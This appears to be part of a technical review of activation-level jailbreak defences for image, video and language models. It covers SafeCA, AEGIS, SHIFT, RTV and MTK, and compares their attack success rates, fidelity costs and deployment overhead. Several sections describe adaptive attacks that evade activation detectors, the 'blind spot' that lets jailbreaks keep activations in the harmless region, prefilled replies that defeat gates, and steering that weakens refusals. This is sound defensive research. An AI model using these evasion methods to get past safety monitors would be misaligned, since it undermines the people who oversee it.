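On these measures, SafeCA is both safer and closer to the original videos than VideoEraser and SAFREE. Compared with T2VShield, its attack success rate is 5.8 points lower on T2VSafetyBench and 1.6 points lower on SafeWatch, but its videos are less close to the originals, with a $D_{\text{semantic}}$ 42% higher and an SSIM 0.03 lower. The SafeWatch difference is about five of 300 prompts, which could easily be chance. Liang and colleagues describe SafeCA's scores on harmless prompts as "optimal or near optimal", although T2VShield does better on both $D_{\text{semantic}}$ and SSIM.

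The keyword filter's perfect score is to be expected if none of the 100 harmless prompts contains a forbidden word, because the filter then leaves every video unchanged. A filter that blocks the word "blood" would also reject a request for a video about blood donation, but a test without such prompts cannot detect this.

Even so, the filter lowers the attack success rate by about 9 points on both benchmarks without altering any of these harmless videos. But it lets through 48.57% of prompts optimised to jailbreak video models, about twice as many as SafeCA, so it cannot replace SafeCA.

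### Language models: knowledge survives better than obedience

In their tests of CC-Delta, Assogba and colleagues limit how much usefulness each defence can lose. They measure knowledge with MMLU, instruction following with IFEval, and fluency with a language model as judge. With a limit of 0.1, for example, they pick the safest settings for which no measure falls by more than 0.1. Applying the limit to each measure separately stops a good average from hiding a large loss on one of them.

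CC-Delta could raise safety considerably on all four models with almost no change in MMLU. Contrastive Activation Addition, which steers the original activations without a sparse autoencoder, struggled to do this on three of the four. CC-Delta preserved usefulness better in 11 of 12 comparisons (three measures on each of four models) and tied on MMLU for Llama 3.1 8B. Circuit Breakers, a defence that retrains the model, reduced fluency almost to zero on every model except Llama.

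Unlike MMLU scores, IFEval scores fell roughly in a straight line as safety rose. This would make sense if jailbreaks work partly by giving instructions, such as to play a role or answer in a certain format. A defence that weakens the model's response to those instructions may also weaken its response to harmless ones. Knowledge of law or genetics has no such connection with jailbreaks, so its overlap with the steering vector should be closer to random. The contrast fits Wolf and colleagues' distinction between related and unrelated tasks, although neither study tested this explanation directly.

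CC-Delta's comparison has two weaknesses. The method has two adjustable settings, so if the best result is selected using the test data, having more combinations to choose from gives it an advantage. The three measures also leave out over-refusal, since even the fluency judge scores only answers to harmful requests.

Other studies do measure over-refusal, and TERM did better on it than the seven other run-time defences in its tests. AttentionSwitch and DDPO rejected attacks at rates less than a percentage point apart, but DDPO left nearly four times as many harmless requests unanswered as AttentionSwitch did.

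### Which design choices reduce the cost

The overlap argument suggests that a defence would affect harmless prompts less if it acted on fewer of them, changed fewer parts of the model, or made each change smaller. Several experiments test one of these choices more or less in isolation by comparing versions of the same defence.

| Choice | Versions compared | Safety | Fidelity or usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
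| Gate | SHIFT with its gate, or with a constant strength | 105 or 85 detections | FID rises by 0.28 or 0.67 |
| Small region | SafeCtrl in the unsafe region, or everywhere | 55 or 48 detections | FID of 12.14 or 20.69 |
| Few heads | AttentionSwitch on 20% of heads, or on all | 96.6% or 92.3% of attacks rejected | 97.7% or 97.4% of harmless requests answered |
| Which heads | AEGIS on selected heads, or on random ones (nudity) | 3% or 0% of visual synonyms succeed | FID of 69 or 260 |

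SafeCtrl provides the clearest evidence, because its two versions use the same suppression and differ only in where it acts. AttentionSwitch also isolates one factor, the number of heads, but the benefit there is mainly greater safety, since the rate of answering harmless requests differs by only 0.3 points.

The evidence for gates is good but less well controlled. SHIFT's ungated version uses a constant strength, so the comparison changes both when the defence acts and how strongly it acts. One way to separate these effects would be to adjust the ungated version's strength until it left 105 detections, then compare FID.

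Limiting the size of the change has the least direct support. The main results for SHIFT and SafeCA come from versions with limits in place, so they don't show how much the limits help. The theorem suggests that limits should help, because the loss grows with the square of the change. AEGIS is a partial counterexample, since its changes can be very large, yet FID on ordinary captions hardly changes, probably because its selected heads rarely react to those captions. For such a defence, a limit would matter most on the hard negatives that do open the gate.

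## Do the defences hold against new attacks and attackers who know them?

Researchers calibrate a feature-level defence on particular prompts and a particular model, and most published results come from similar conditions. An operator will meet kinds of attack missing from the calibration data, will probably move to a newer model, and may face attackers who know how the defence works. Each situation needs its own test, because a defence can do well in one and badly in another.

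### Attack types outside the calibration data

AEGIS, the defence by Huang and colleagues, does well against prompts that were not used to choose its attention heads, at least on its original model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack success rate (ASR) for nudity was only 1% to 9% on the three such prompt sets.

A new kind of harm is a harder test than a new way of asking for a familiar one. Sexual content was a new kind of harm for SafeDIG, the sparse-autoencoder method by Xue and colleagues. SafeDIG reduced the share of sexual prompts that produced at least one unsafe image in ten attempts by about a third, from 44.6% to 30.3% on FLUX.1-dev and from 68.0% to 44.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. However, it needs a few examples of the new harm, so a category that nobody had anticipated could still get past it.

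### Moving to another model

Huang and colleagues also tested AEGIS on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1-dev, after locating the important heads again in each model. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded without and with AEGIS.

| Concept | Attack prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | I2P | 45 → 2 | 33 → 2 | 37 → 13 |
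| Nudity | MMA-Diffusion | 73 → 1 | 31 → 1 | 39 → 7 |
| Nudity | Ring-A-Bell | 94 → 9 | 82 → 17 | 86 → 48 |
| Nudity | Visual synonyms | 98 → 3 | 54 → 2 | 85 → 40 |
| Violence | I2P | 13 → 1 | 12 → 1 | 13 → 8 |
| Violence | Ring-A-Bell | 49 → 3 | 22 → 1 | 86 → 12 |
| Violence | Visual synonyms | 65 → 0 | 51 → 4 | 58 → 26 |

The defence transfers well to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which also has a U-Net. On FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion transformer, it beats the four other defences in the comparison, but nearly half the Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity succeed. It works best on the oldest model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022, two years before FLUX.1.

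The figures for FLUX.1-dev are also less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Of the 20 nudity rates for AEGIS and competing defences, 19 correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 67, but none of the four undefended rates does. The undefended Ring-A-Bell rate of 86.32% matches 82 of 95. The defended and undefended rates may therefore come from different samples. With 67 prompts, the standard error of a rate near 50% is about 6 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between 9% and 48%.

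The fall from 86% to 12% for violence is more doubtful. The undefended rate of 86.32% is identical to the nudity figure and doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 235 violence prompts, so it may be a copying error. With two competing defences that had no effect on violence in the I2P test, 37% and 39% of the 235 prompts still succeeded, so the true undefended rate could be closer to 40%.

AEGIS might be weaker on FLUX.1-dev because joint attention gives harmful content more ways to affect the picture, so a small group of heads may control less of the result. The settings could also be too mild. FID on ordinary captions hardly moved, which suggests that an operator could change more heads, or change them more strongly, before harmless pictures got worse. Plotting ASR against FID for several strengths on FLUX.1-dev would help distinguish these explanations.

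Older defences can reduce unsafe output on one diffusion transformer but increase it on another. In Xue and colleagues' tests, SAFREE raised the share of I2P prompts with at least one unsafe image from 54.0% to 61.3% on FLUX.1-dev, but lowered it from 77.8% to 67.0% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. A weight-editing method listed as Erasing followed the same pattern. Some of the difference may come from how well they chose the settings for each model.

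Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large also dates from 2024, so neither study includes an image generator from 2025 or 2026. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation*, however, examines FLUX.1-kontext, an editing model from 2025. For video, SafeCA's main results are on Open-Sora and CogVideo. A defence would need to be recalibrated and retested for a newer generator, and it may not match the old success rates, given the decline from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to FLUX.1-dev.

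### An attacker who knows AEGIS

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs prompts to evade a particular defence. Huang and colleagues simulated an attacker with full access to the model and to AEGIS. They used a program to search for prompts that produced a weak response along the anchor directions in the selected heads but stayed close to the original prompt. The share of harmful images stayed near zero at every balance they tried between these two aims. They conclude that evading the defence does not bring the harmful content back.

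This is limited evidence, because a real attacker wants a harmful picture and neither of the search's objectives depends on the image. As the prompts became better at avoiding the heads, they also moved sharply away from the original prompt, so they may have stopped describing the forbidden scene.

A simple control would run the same prompts with AEGIS switched off. If the images were still harmless, the near-zero rate would provide no evidence about the defence. A stronger test would search for prompts that produce harmful images while AEGIS is running, and judge success by the images produced.

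AEGIS's gate should make evasion harder because it opens fully at a cosine similarity of only 0.01. An attacker who lowers a head's similarity to the anchor from 0.30 to 0.05 therefore gains nothing. The similarity has to fall almost to zero, presumably in many heads at once. Reporting how often the gate closed during the search would show whether the simulated attacker achieved this.

SafeCA's threat model gives the attacker only black-box access, so the published success rates don't estimate what someone with a copy of the defended model could achieve.

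### Rebuilding JBShield's detector

Derya and Sunar showed that an attacker who knows JBShield can defeat it, then built a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). RTV reads the last five tokens of the prompt at three layers, whereas JBShield reads one token at one layer for each concept. RTV only flags prompts, but it could be used to trigger a defence that changes activations.

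RTV starts from the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. For layer $l$ and token position $p$, it measures how closely the activation $h$ aligns with that layer's refusal direction $r_l$:

$$F_{l,p} = \cos\big(r_l,\ h_l^{(p)}\big)$$

Three layers and five positions give 15 numbers, which Derya and Sunar call a fingerprint. They record fingerprints for 100 harmless and 100 openly harmful prompts, and compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each group. The distance of a new fingerprint $f$ from a group is its Mahalanobis distance:

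$$d = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f - \mu)}$$

This distance accounts for which entries of the fingerprint normally rise and fall together. Suppose two entries both average 0.20 for harmless prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.9. A prompt with (0.25, 0.25) is at a distance of about 1. A prompt with (0.25, 0.15) is at a distance of about 4.5 because the two entries rarely move in opposite directions, even though each is still only 0.05 from its average.

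RTV flags a prompt if it is far from both groups. An openly harmful request is close to the harmful group, so it passes the detector, and the model should refuse it on its own. Jailbreaks tend to resemble neither group, and their alignment with the refusal direction changes between layers differently from that of ordinary prompts. The detector therefore needs no examples of jailbreaks.

RTV detected all 164 prompts designed against JBShield at a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, and 81% at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Derya and Sunar also tried nine standard attack types on Llama 3 8B, with 50 prompts each. RTV caught every prompt for five types and 96% for a sixth, but was weaker than JBShield on the other three.

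| Attack type | JBShield (%) | RTV (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98 | 88 |
| AutoDAN | 97 | 72 |
| PAIR | 77 | 58 |

PAIR prompts read like natural language, and Derya and Sunar think their activations are close to those of harmless requests. JBShield also had an advantage because it was given examples of each type of attack beforehand.

The adaptive tests were stricter than the one for AEGIS, because the simulated attackers had to both get a harmful answer and avoid detection. They knew RTV's measurements, calibration data and threshold. The best of them succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and needed about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. Detection was the main obstacle, since the success rate for getting a harmful answer alone was about 95%. Derya and Sunar say the two aims conflict, because preventing a refusal means moving activations along the refusal direction, which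 also moves the fingerprint away from that of a harmless prompt.

With only 100 attempts, the measured success rate of 7% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 3% to 14%. It also applies only to that search. Most attempts used nearly all of their 600 permitted steps, so a longer search might succeed more often. RTV also missed 42% of the prompts from PAIR, an attack designed without knowledge of RTV. A missed prompt isn't necessarily a successful jailbreak, but an attacker who knows RTV could start from a type of prompt that it detects poorly.

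Reading more values does not by itself make a detector hard to bypass. Derya and Sunar cite work by Bailey and colleagues, who bypassed detectors that applied the same distance measure to raw activations with thousands of entries. If RTV is stronger, the likely reason is that an attacker must both prevent a refusal and look harmless, and these goals conflict.

### Four detectors and a different kind of signal

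Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, attacked four other detectors, using an attack designed for each. HiddenDetect compares activations with a refusal direction, and HSF runs a small classifier on the last layer. SaP learns a safe region with flat boundaries in one layer's activation space. GradSafe uses the model's gradients instead of its activations.

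Their measure of an attack's success combines two rates:

$$\text{eASR} = \text{ASR} \times (1 - \text{TPR})$$

Here ASR counts every successful prompt, detected or not, and TPR is the share of prompts the detector flags. The product estimates how many prompts both work and escape detection. The table gives the results in per cent, including the team's own detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK).

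| Detector | Llama 2 7B, flagged | Llama 2 7B, eASR | Vicuna 7B, flagged | Vicuna 7B, eASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4 | 78 | 0 | 90 |
| SaP | 0 | 62 | 0 | 92 |
| HSF | 28 | 48 | 0 | 90 |
| GradSafe | 12 | 50 | 0 | 81 |
| MTK | 76 | 17 | 85 | 13 |

The four older detectors average 60% on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna, so they provide little protection once the attacker knows them. This matters for feature-level defences because a gate is a detector, and the intervention behind it runs only if the gate opens.

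MTK uses an activation's neighbours, not its position. At every layer, it ranks a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts by distance from the new prompt. If the six nearest prompts are harmful and the seventh is harmless, the nearest harmless prompt has rank 7. MTK then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts. The lowest possible average is 5.5, which occurs when the ten nearest prompts are all harmless.

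The list of ranks from the first layer to the last is the prompt's trajectory. Harmless prompts stay near other harmless prompts throughout, while jailbreaks move between harmful and harmless neighbours. A separate algorithm, an isolation forest, learns what harmless trajectories look like and flags unusual ones. It repeatedly divides the data at random points and treats a trajectory as unusual if it takes only a few divisions to separate it from the rest.

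In tests without adaptive attacks, MTK did well on ten attack types that it had no examples of. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so guessing would give 0.5. MTK's AUROC averaged between 0.92 and 0.95 over the ten attacks on each of four models. Its AUROC for PAIR on Llama 3 8B was 0.94, so MTK may handle natural-sounding prompts better than RTV, though the two studies use different measures.

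The new attack types did not always contain new requests. The bank and the test jailbreaks both draw on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. This overlap probably had little effect, since results on Llama 2 were about as good when the bank's harmful prompts came from another source.

MTK also flagged 2% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, while HSF flagged 32%. That comparison is less fair, because 200 of the harmless prompts in MTK's bank come from the same benchmark as the test requests. Giving HSF similar examples lowered its false alarm rate to 27%, but it also caught fewer jailbreaks.

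The adaptive results for MTK need some caution. A rank changes in jumps, so an attacker can't use gradients to reduce it directly. Zhang and colleagues tried three substitutes for simulated attackers to optimise instead, and the highest eASR for any of them was 19%. Those substitutes worked poorly, but prompts that evade MTK might still exist, and a search that doesn't need gradients might find them.

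Multiplying the two rates also assumes that successful jailbreaks are neither easier nor harder to detect than failed ones. On Llama 2, 72% of the prompts yielded harmful answers and 24% escaped detection, so the share that did both could be anywhere from 0% to 24%. In Derya and Sunar's adaptive tests, every prompt that escaped detection also yielded a harmful answer. If the same were true here, that share would be 24% on Llama 2 and 15% on Vicuna.

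The Llama 2 sample may also be small, because MTK's detection rate at all nine settings, in tests of the attack used for the table, matches a whole number of prompts out of 21. If 76% means 16 of 21, the true rate could plausibly lie between 55% and 89%. There would still be a gap between MTK and most of the older detectors, but both models date from 2023, so the result needs confirming on current models.

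### What a gate cannot detect

These failures have a common cause, according to Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*. Many gates compare an activation $h$ with a reference $R$ built from harmless prompts. The reference can be a single direction, a cone around it or a larger region. With $\tau$ for a threshold, the rule is

$$\text{intervene only if } \text{align}(h, R) < \tau$$

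Suppose harmless prompts have an alignment of 0.6 to 0.9 and the gate opens below 0.5. An openly harmful request with an alignment of 0.2 triggers the defence, but a jailbreak with an alignment of 0.7 doesn't, so the strength of the intervention makes no difference. Rechecking at every generated word doesn't help as long as the alignment stays above 0.5.

In this form the argument is almost true by definition, but it takes evidence to show that an attack can keep its activations inside the harmless region and still obtain a harmful answer. The attack on SaP provides that evidence. SaP defines its safe region explicitly, yet it flagged none of the adaptive prompts, and 62% of them succeeded on Llama 2 and 92% on Vicuna. Zhang and colleagues note that a region with many flat boundaries still leaves an attacker much freedom in a space with thousands of dimensions.

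SafeCA's mask has this weakness in principle, because it acts only on attention responses outside the range measured on harmless prompts. AEGIS uses a harmful anchor, so an attack that stays away from it would also pass. Mitra applies the argument only to gates that read a single layer, but it extends to gates that read several, since an attack that looks harmless at every layer would pass. Meeting more conditions at once should be harder, which would explain why RTV and MTK let through far fewer adaptive prompts.

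A defence without a gate acts on every prompt, so an attacker has to overcome the change it makes. CC-Delta, for example, adds the same vector for every prompt. A gate protects fidelity but also gives attackers a specific mechanism to evade.

Mitra also compared four defences and an undefended baseline on seven chat models (7 to 31 billion parameters) under five types of attack. One defence adds a refusal vector to every prompt. CAST adds it only when the activation is far from a harmless reference, AlphaSteer learns a correction that should be close to zero for harmless prompts, and the fourth uses a trained classifier to decide when to intervene. Mitra's main claim was that all four fail when the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply.

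That claim no longer has experimental support, because in a November 2026 note Mitra reported errors in the evaluation code and said that the paper's empirical results are not supported. The comparison therefore can't be used to rank the four defences. Mitra maintains that the theoretical argument doesn't depend on the experiments. That is true of the general rule above, but the published proof relied on the experiments to show that such an attack gets past the gate.

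The proposed remedy is a second check after the reply has begun. A linear classifier uses the average activation over the first five generated tokens, and if it detects a harmful answer, the system stops and returns a refusal. This is plausible because activations at that point reflect the answer being written as well as the wording of the prompt. AEGIS does something similar for images by recomputing its gate at every denoising step.

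A second check also has limits. An attacker who knows the classifier could try to get the opening of the reply classified as harmless, and the check would miss harm that starts after the fifth token. Mitra's correction also covers the results for this remedy, so the paper doesn't yet show how many attacks the check would stop.

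## What does it take to run such a defence in a working system?

A feature-level defence requires access to the model's weights and control over the code that runs them. It protects only hosted models, because anyone who runs an open model can switch the defence off.

### Reaching the right activations

The methods differ in where the operator has to intervene in the model. SHIFT changes the text tokens' activations after a block has finished, while SafeCA has to scale keys and values inside the attention calculation. Konovalova and colleagues point out that the end of a block is a standard connection point in transformers, whereas the code inside attention varies from model to model.

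AEGIS needs the separate vector that each selected head contributes. Most software never computes these vectors, because it joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by one matrix. But a layer's attention output $O$ is the sum of the head vectors, so the operator can compute $v_m$ for the selected heads $S$ only and correct the total:

$$O_{\text{new}} = O - \sum_{m \in S} \alpha\, w_m\, \lVert v_m\rVert\, \hat{a}_m$$

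Methods that edit whole attention maps are harder to run, because fast attention software avoids storing those maps. With 4,096 image tokens and 512 text tokens, one head in FLUX.1 has about 21 million attention weights, and all 1,368 heads together have 29 billion. At two bytes each, that is 58 GB for a single denoising step, more than twice the size of the model. Introspective Attention Modulation would need this much memory if it kept every head's map at that resolution.

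### Sora: a defence that works on the prompt

Liang and colleagues also propose a way to use SafeCA with closed video generators such as Sora. They trace abnormal attention responses back to the prompt words that cause them, rewrite the prompt without those words, and send the new version to Sora. Sora itself is unchanged, so this is in effect an input defence that uses activations to help choose which words to remove.

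Those activations cannot come from Sora, which does not expose them, so they presumably come from an open model. The method therefore relies on both models reacting to the same words in the same way. If Sora links a harmless phrase to a harmful picture but the open model does not, the method will not flag the prompt. Visual synonyms are also a problem. If the method flagged "spilled red paint", it would single out "red" or "paint", and rewriting either word would change a request that may be innocent.

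The evidence from Sora is a single example, in which the rewritten prompt leaves out the swimwear but keeps the beach and the water. Liang and colleagues list two other commercial generators, Kling and Luma, in their experimental setup, but they report no attack success rate for any of the three. One successful rewrite does not show how often the method works. Nor does it show whether the attention signal helps, since a language model might have made the same change from the prompt alone. Running a few hundred prompts through Sora, rewritten with and without the attention signal, would answer both questions.

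### Added time

On one NVIDIA A40 GPU, SafeCA adds 0.1 seconds per video. A keyword filter takes 0.02 seconds, and T2VShield, which rewrites the prompt and inspects the finished video, takes 17.1 seconds. SafeCA acts in 16 blocks at each of 60 steps, or 960 times per video, so each operation takes about a tenth of a millisecond on average, which is feasible for a few small multiplications.

The same comparison gives 545.1 seconds for SAFREE and 672.7 for VideoEraser, yet Liang and colleagues describe T2VShield as the slowest defence. The two long times may include generating the video, while the others count only the added work. The 0.1-second figure would not apply to the Sora method if the operator first had to run a second video model to obtain the alarm.

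Huang and colleagues timed AEGIS on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an NVIDIA RTX 4090, generating 512 × 512-pixel images one at a time in 50 steps each.

| Defence | Seconds per image | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| AEGIS | 3.99 | 28% |
| SLD | 4.39 | 41% |
| SAFREE | 4.43 | 42% |
| SAeUron | 11.60 | 273% |

Huang and colleagues call the overhead of AEGIS slight. A single user would hardly notice the extra 0.9 seconds, but a service whose processors are always busy would produce 22% fewer images. Such a service would also generate several images at once, which could change the overhead.

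The time may also depend on how the operator obtains the anchor vector. The pseudocode for AEGIS computes it from the current image's queries at every step, but according to a comment, the operator can also store it and reuse it for other images. This saves computation, but a vector from another image gives a slightly different direction, so an operator who reuses one should measure safety again as well as speed.

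These times do not show whether SafeCA or AEGIS is faster, because the tests ran on different processors and one generated videos while the other generated images.

### Calibration data

| Method | Examples | For a new kind of harm | For a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCA | About 64 harmless prompts | No new examples in principle | New reference and choice of blocks |
| AEGIS | 60 unsafe and 60 harmless prompts per concept | New anchor, examples, heads and strength | New heads and settings |
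| SHIFT | 20 prompt pairs for an object or style, 135 for nudity and other broad categories | New pairs, directions and classifiers | New directions and classifiers, except between the two FLUX.1 versions tested |

SafeCA needs no examples of a new harm because its reference describes only harmless prompts, but those prompts must be typical of what users write. If the reference contains short English captions and users start sending long prompts in other languages, the attention patterns of harmless prompts may look abnormal. The threshold also depends on few data points, since with 64 prompts and an 85% quantile, only about ten responses lie above it. An operator could reduce both problems by sampling more prompts from real traffic and removing any attacks.

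AEGIS takes more work to set up than the number of examples suggests. The classifier that selects the heads trains within seconds, but the operator first has to run the image model on all 120 prompts to record their activations. At 3.11 seconds each, that takes about six minutes on the RTX 4090, plus the time for recording. Choosing the strength takes much longer, because generating images for 1,000 ordinary captions takes 66 minutes for each setting, not counting any tests against attacks.

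Konovalova and colleagues timed the whole construction for SHIFT on an NVIDIA A100. It took 8.3 minutes with 20 pairs and 15.8 minutes with 135. In the 135-pair run, fitting the classifiers took seven and a half minutes and running FLUX.1 took only two and a half, because SHIFT needs just the first denoising step for each prompt. At this rate, seven categories of harm would take under two hours, compared with 5.6 hours for EraseAnything, which Konovalova and colleagues put at 48 minutes per concept.

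Each concept takes up 243 MB, including 182 MB for the classifiers and 57 MB for the directions. Seven concepts therefore need about 1.7 GB, which is small compared with the roughly 24 GB of FLUX.1's weights.

A new category of harm may be harder to recognise than the old ones. Konovalova and colleagues tested SHIFT's classifiers on held-out pairs of prompts. The average AUROC over all blocks and concepts was 0.951, but the score for shocking content in one early block was 0.771. Even these scores may be optimistic, because a classifier could do well by recognising a single word. Each prompt with the concept is a neutral prompt with a word such as "hate" or "violence" added at the end. Held-out prompts that describe the harm without naming it would be a better check.

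SHIFT's strength needs little adjustment between categories. With the same base strength, the gate produced typical strengths from 0.69 to 10.90, depending on the concept. But the gate needs new settings for other models. Konovalova and colleagues capped it at 0.15 on FLUX.1 and 0.3 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. For artistic styles, they also added a lower threshold, because a style is often weakly related to many otherwise unrelated prompts.

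### When harmless steering weakens safety

A developer may also steer a model for reasons unrelated to safety, such as making it more helpful. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such steering makes language models easier to jailbreak. In its experiments, the developer controls the steering, and the attacker can only send prompts and read replies.

They used two steering vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 7B. The compliance vector, which points from refusal towards agreement, came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with an opening that refuses and one that agrees to help. The format vector is the difference between the average activations for 400 requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format.

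Both vectors had the intended effect. Compliance steering reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% on Gemma, from 9% to 6% on Llama 2 and from 2% to 0% on Llama 3. Format steering raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points.

Steering also made the models less safe. When Xiong and colleagues sent 400 harmful requests without a jailbreak, compliance steering raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% on Llama 3, and format steering raised it from 0% to 11.5% on Llama 2. They then added three automated attacks that repeatedly revise a prompt. These are the attack success rates on Llama 2, in per cent.

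| Attack | Requests | No steering | Compliance | JSON format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77 | 95 | 88.75 |
| PAIR | 50 | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| TAP | 50 | 20 | 34 | 26 |

The CoP results are the most reliable because they cover 400 requests. For PAIR, the difference between no steering and format steering is only two requests. The paper mentions success rates of up to 99%, but the highest rates it gives for the three models under CoP are 93% to 95%.

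The compliance result is not very surprising. The vector comes from harmless requests, but it points away from refusal, and Arditi and colleagues had already shown that removing the refusal direction makes models answer harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues also chose the vector's strength partly to get a low refusal rate on harmful questions. A developer who measured refusals only on harmless questions might have chosen a weaker vector and lost less safety.

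The format result is more worrying, because JSON has no obvious connection with refusal. According to Xiong and colleagues, both effects arise because safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, where the model either begins a refusal or starts to answer. They think steering makes a refusal less likely at that point, and later words tend to continue what the model has begun. When they compared the models' token probabilities with and without steering, they found the largest differences at the first few tokens. Steering only after the tenth token would test this explanation directly, since harmful answers should then become rarer if it is right.

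Their other explanation is that steering makes harmful requests look harmless inside the model. Suppose the model refuses when the dot product of an activation $h$ and a harm direction $w$ exceeds a threshold. Adding a vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ changes this score to

$$\langle w, h + \alpha v\rangle = \langle w, h\rangle + \alpha\langle w, v\rangle$$

If a request scores 4 and the threshold is 3, steering with $\alpha = 2$ and $\langle w, v\rangle = -0.6$ lowers the score by 1.2 to 2.8, which is below the threshold, so the model answers. In a two-dimensional plot of one late layer, about 60% of harmful requests crossed the boundary to the harmless side under either kind of steering. Such plots distort distances, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is illustrative. Measuring $\langle w, v\rangle$ in the full activation space would be more convincing.

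Steering with a random vector of the same size would be another useful control. Korznikov and colleagues (2025), cited by Xiong and colleagues, found that steering in even random directions can weaken safety. The damage from format steering might therefore come from any disturbance to the model rather than from something specific to JSON.

Xiong and colleagues tried a remedy on Llama 3, building the compliance vector from 50 harmless requests paired with agreement and 50 harmful ones paired with refusal. Harmful answers to direct requests fell from 36% to 5%, close to the 4% measured without steering in this comparison. Under CoP, the rate fell from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% without steering. But the new vector reduced refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to 1%. Because Llama 3 already refused so few, a test on Gemma, which refused 18% of harmless requests, would better show whether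 the remedy keeps the benefit of steering.

Steering can also affect a defence that reads activations. If an operator sets JBShield's thresholds on an unsteered model and later adds a helpfulness vector, the scores may shift and the detector may miss jailbreaks it used to catch. Xiong and colleagues advise developers to attack the steered model before release and again whenever the vector, its strength or its layers change. An operator who combines steering with a feature-level defence should also recalibrate the defence with steering switched on.

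### Reading activations and changing them

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ and Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, both from 2026, are classifiers that read activations in production systems. They do not change the activations, but the system can block a reply if the classifier's score is too high.

A defence that only reads activations is easier to introduce into a working product than one that changes them. An operator can first run the classifier on live traffic without blocking anything and count how many harmless requests it would have stopped. A comparable test of a defence that changes activations would require generating every output twice, with and without the defence. A classifier's mistakes are also easier to notice, because a wrongly blocked request produces a refusal that the user can report. If a defence that changes activations turns tomatoes the wrong colour, the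 user may blame the image generator.

A classifier that only blocks cannot return a safe version of what the user asked for, such as a crime scene without the blood. An operator could first use the gate of a defence such as AEGIS as a classifier, then switch on the intervention once the gate has proved accurate on real requests.

The papers on SafeCA, AEGIS and SHIFT report only experiments. Xiong and colleagues describe steering as attractive to companies that deploy language models, but they too ran their tests on open models. None of these papers shows a developer changing activations to stop jailbreaks in a public product, although a company could do so without publishing it.
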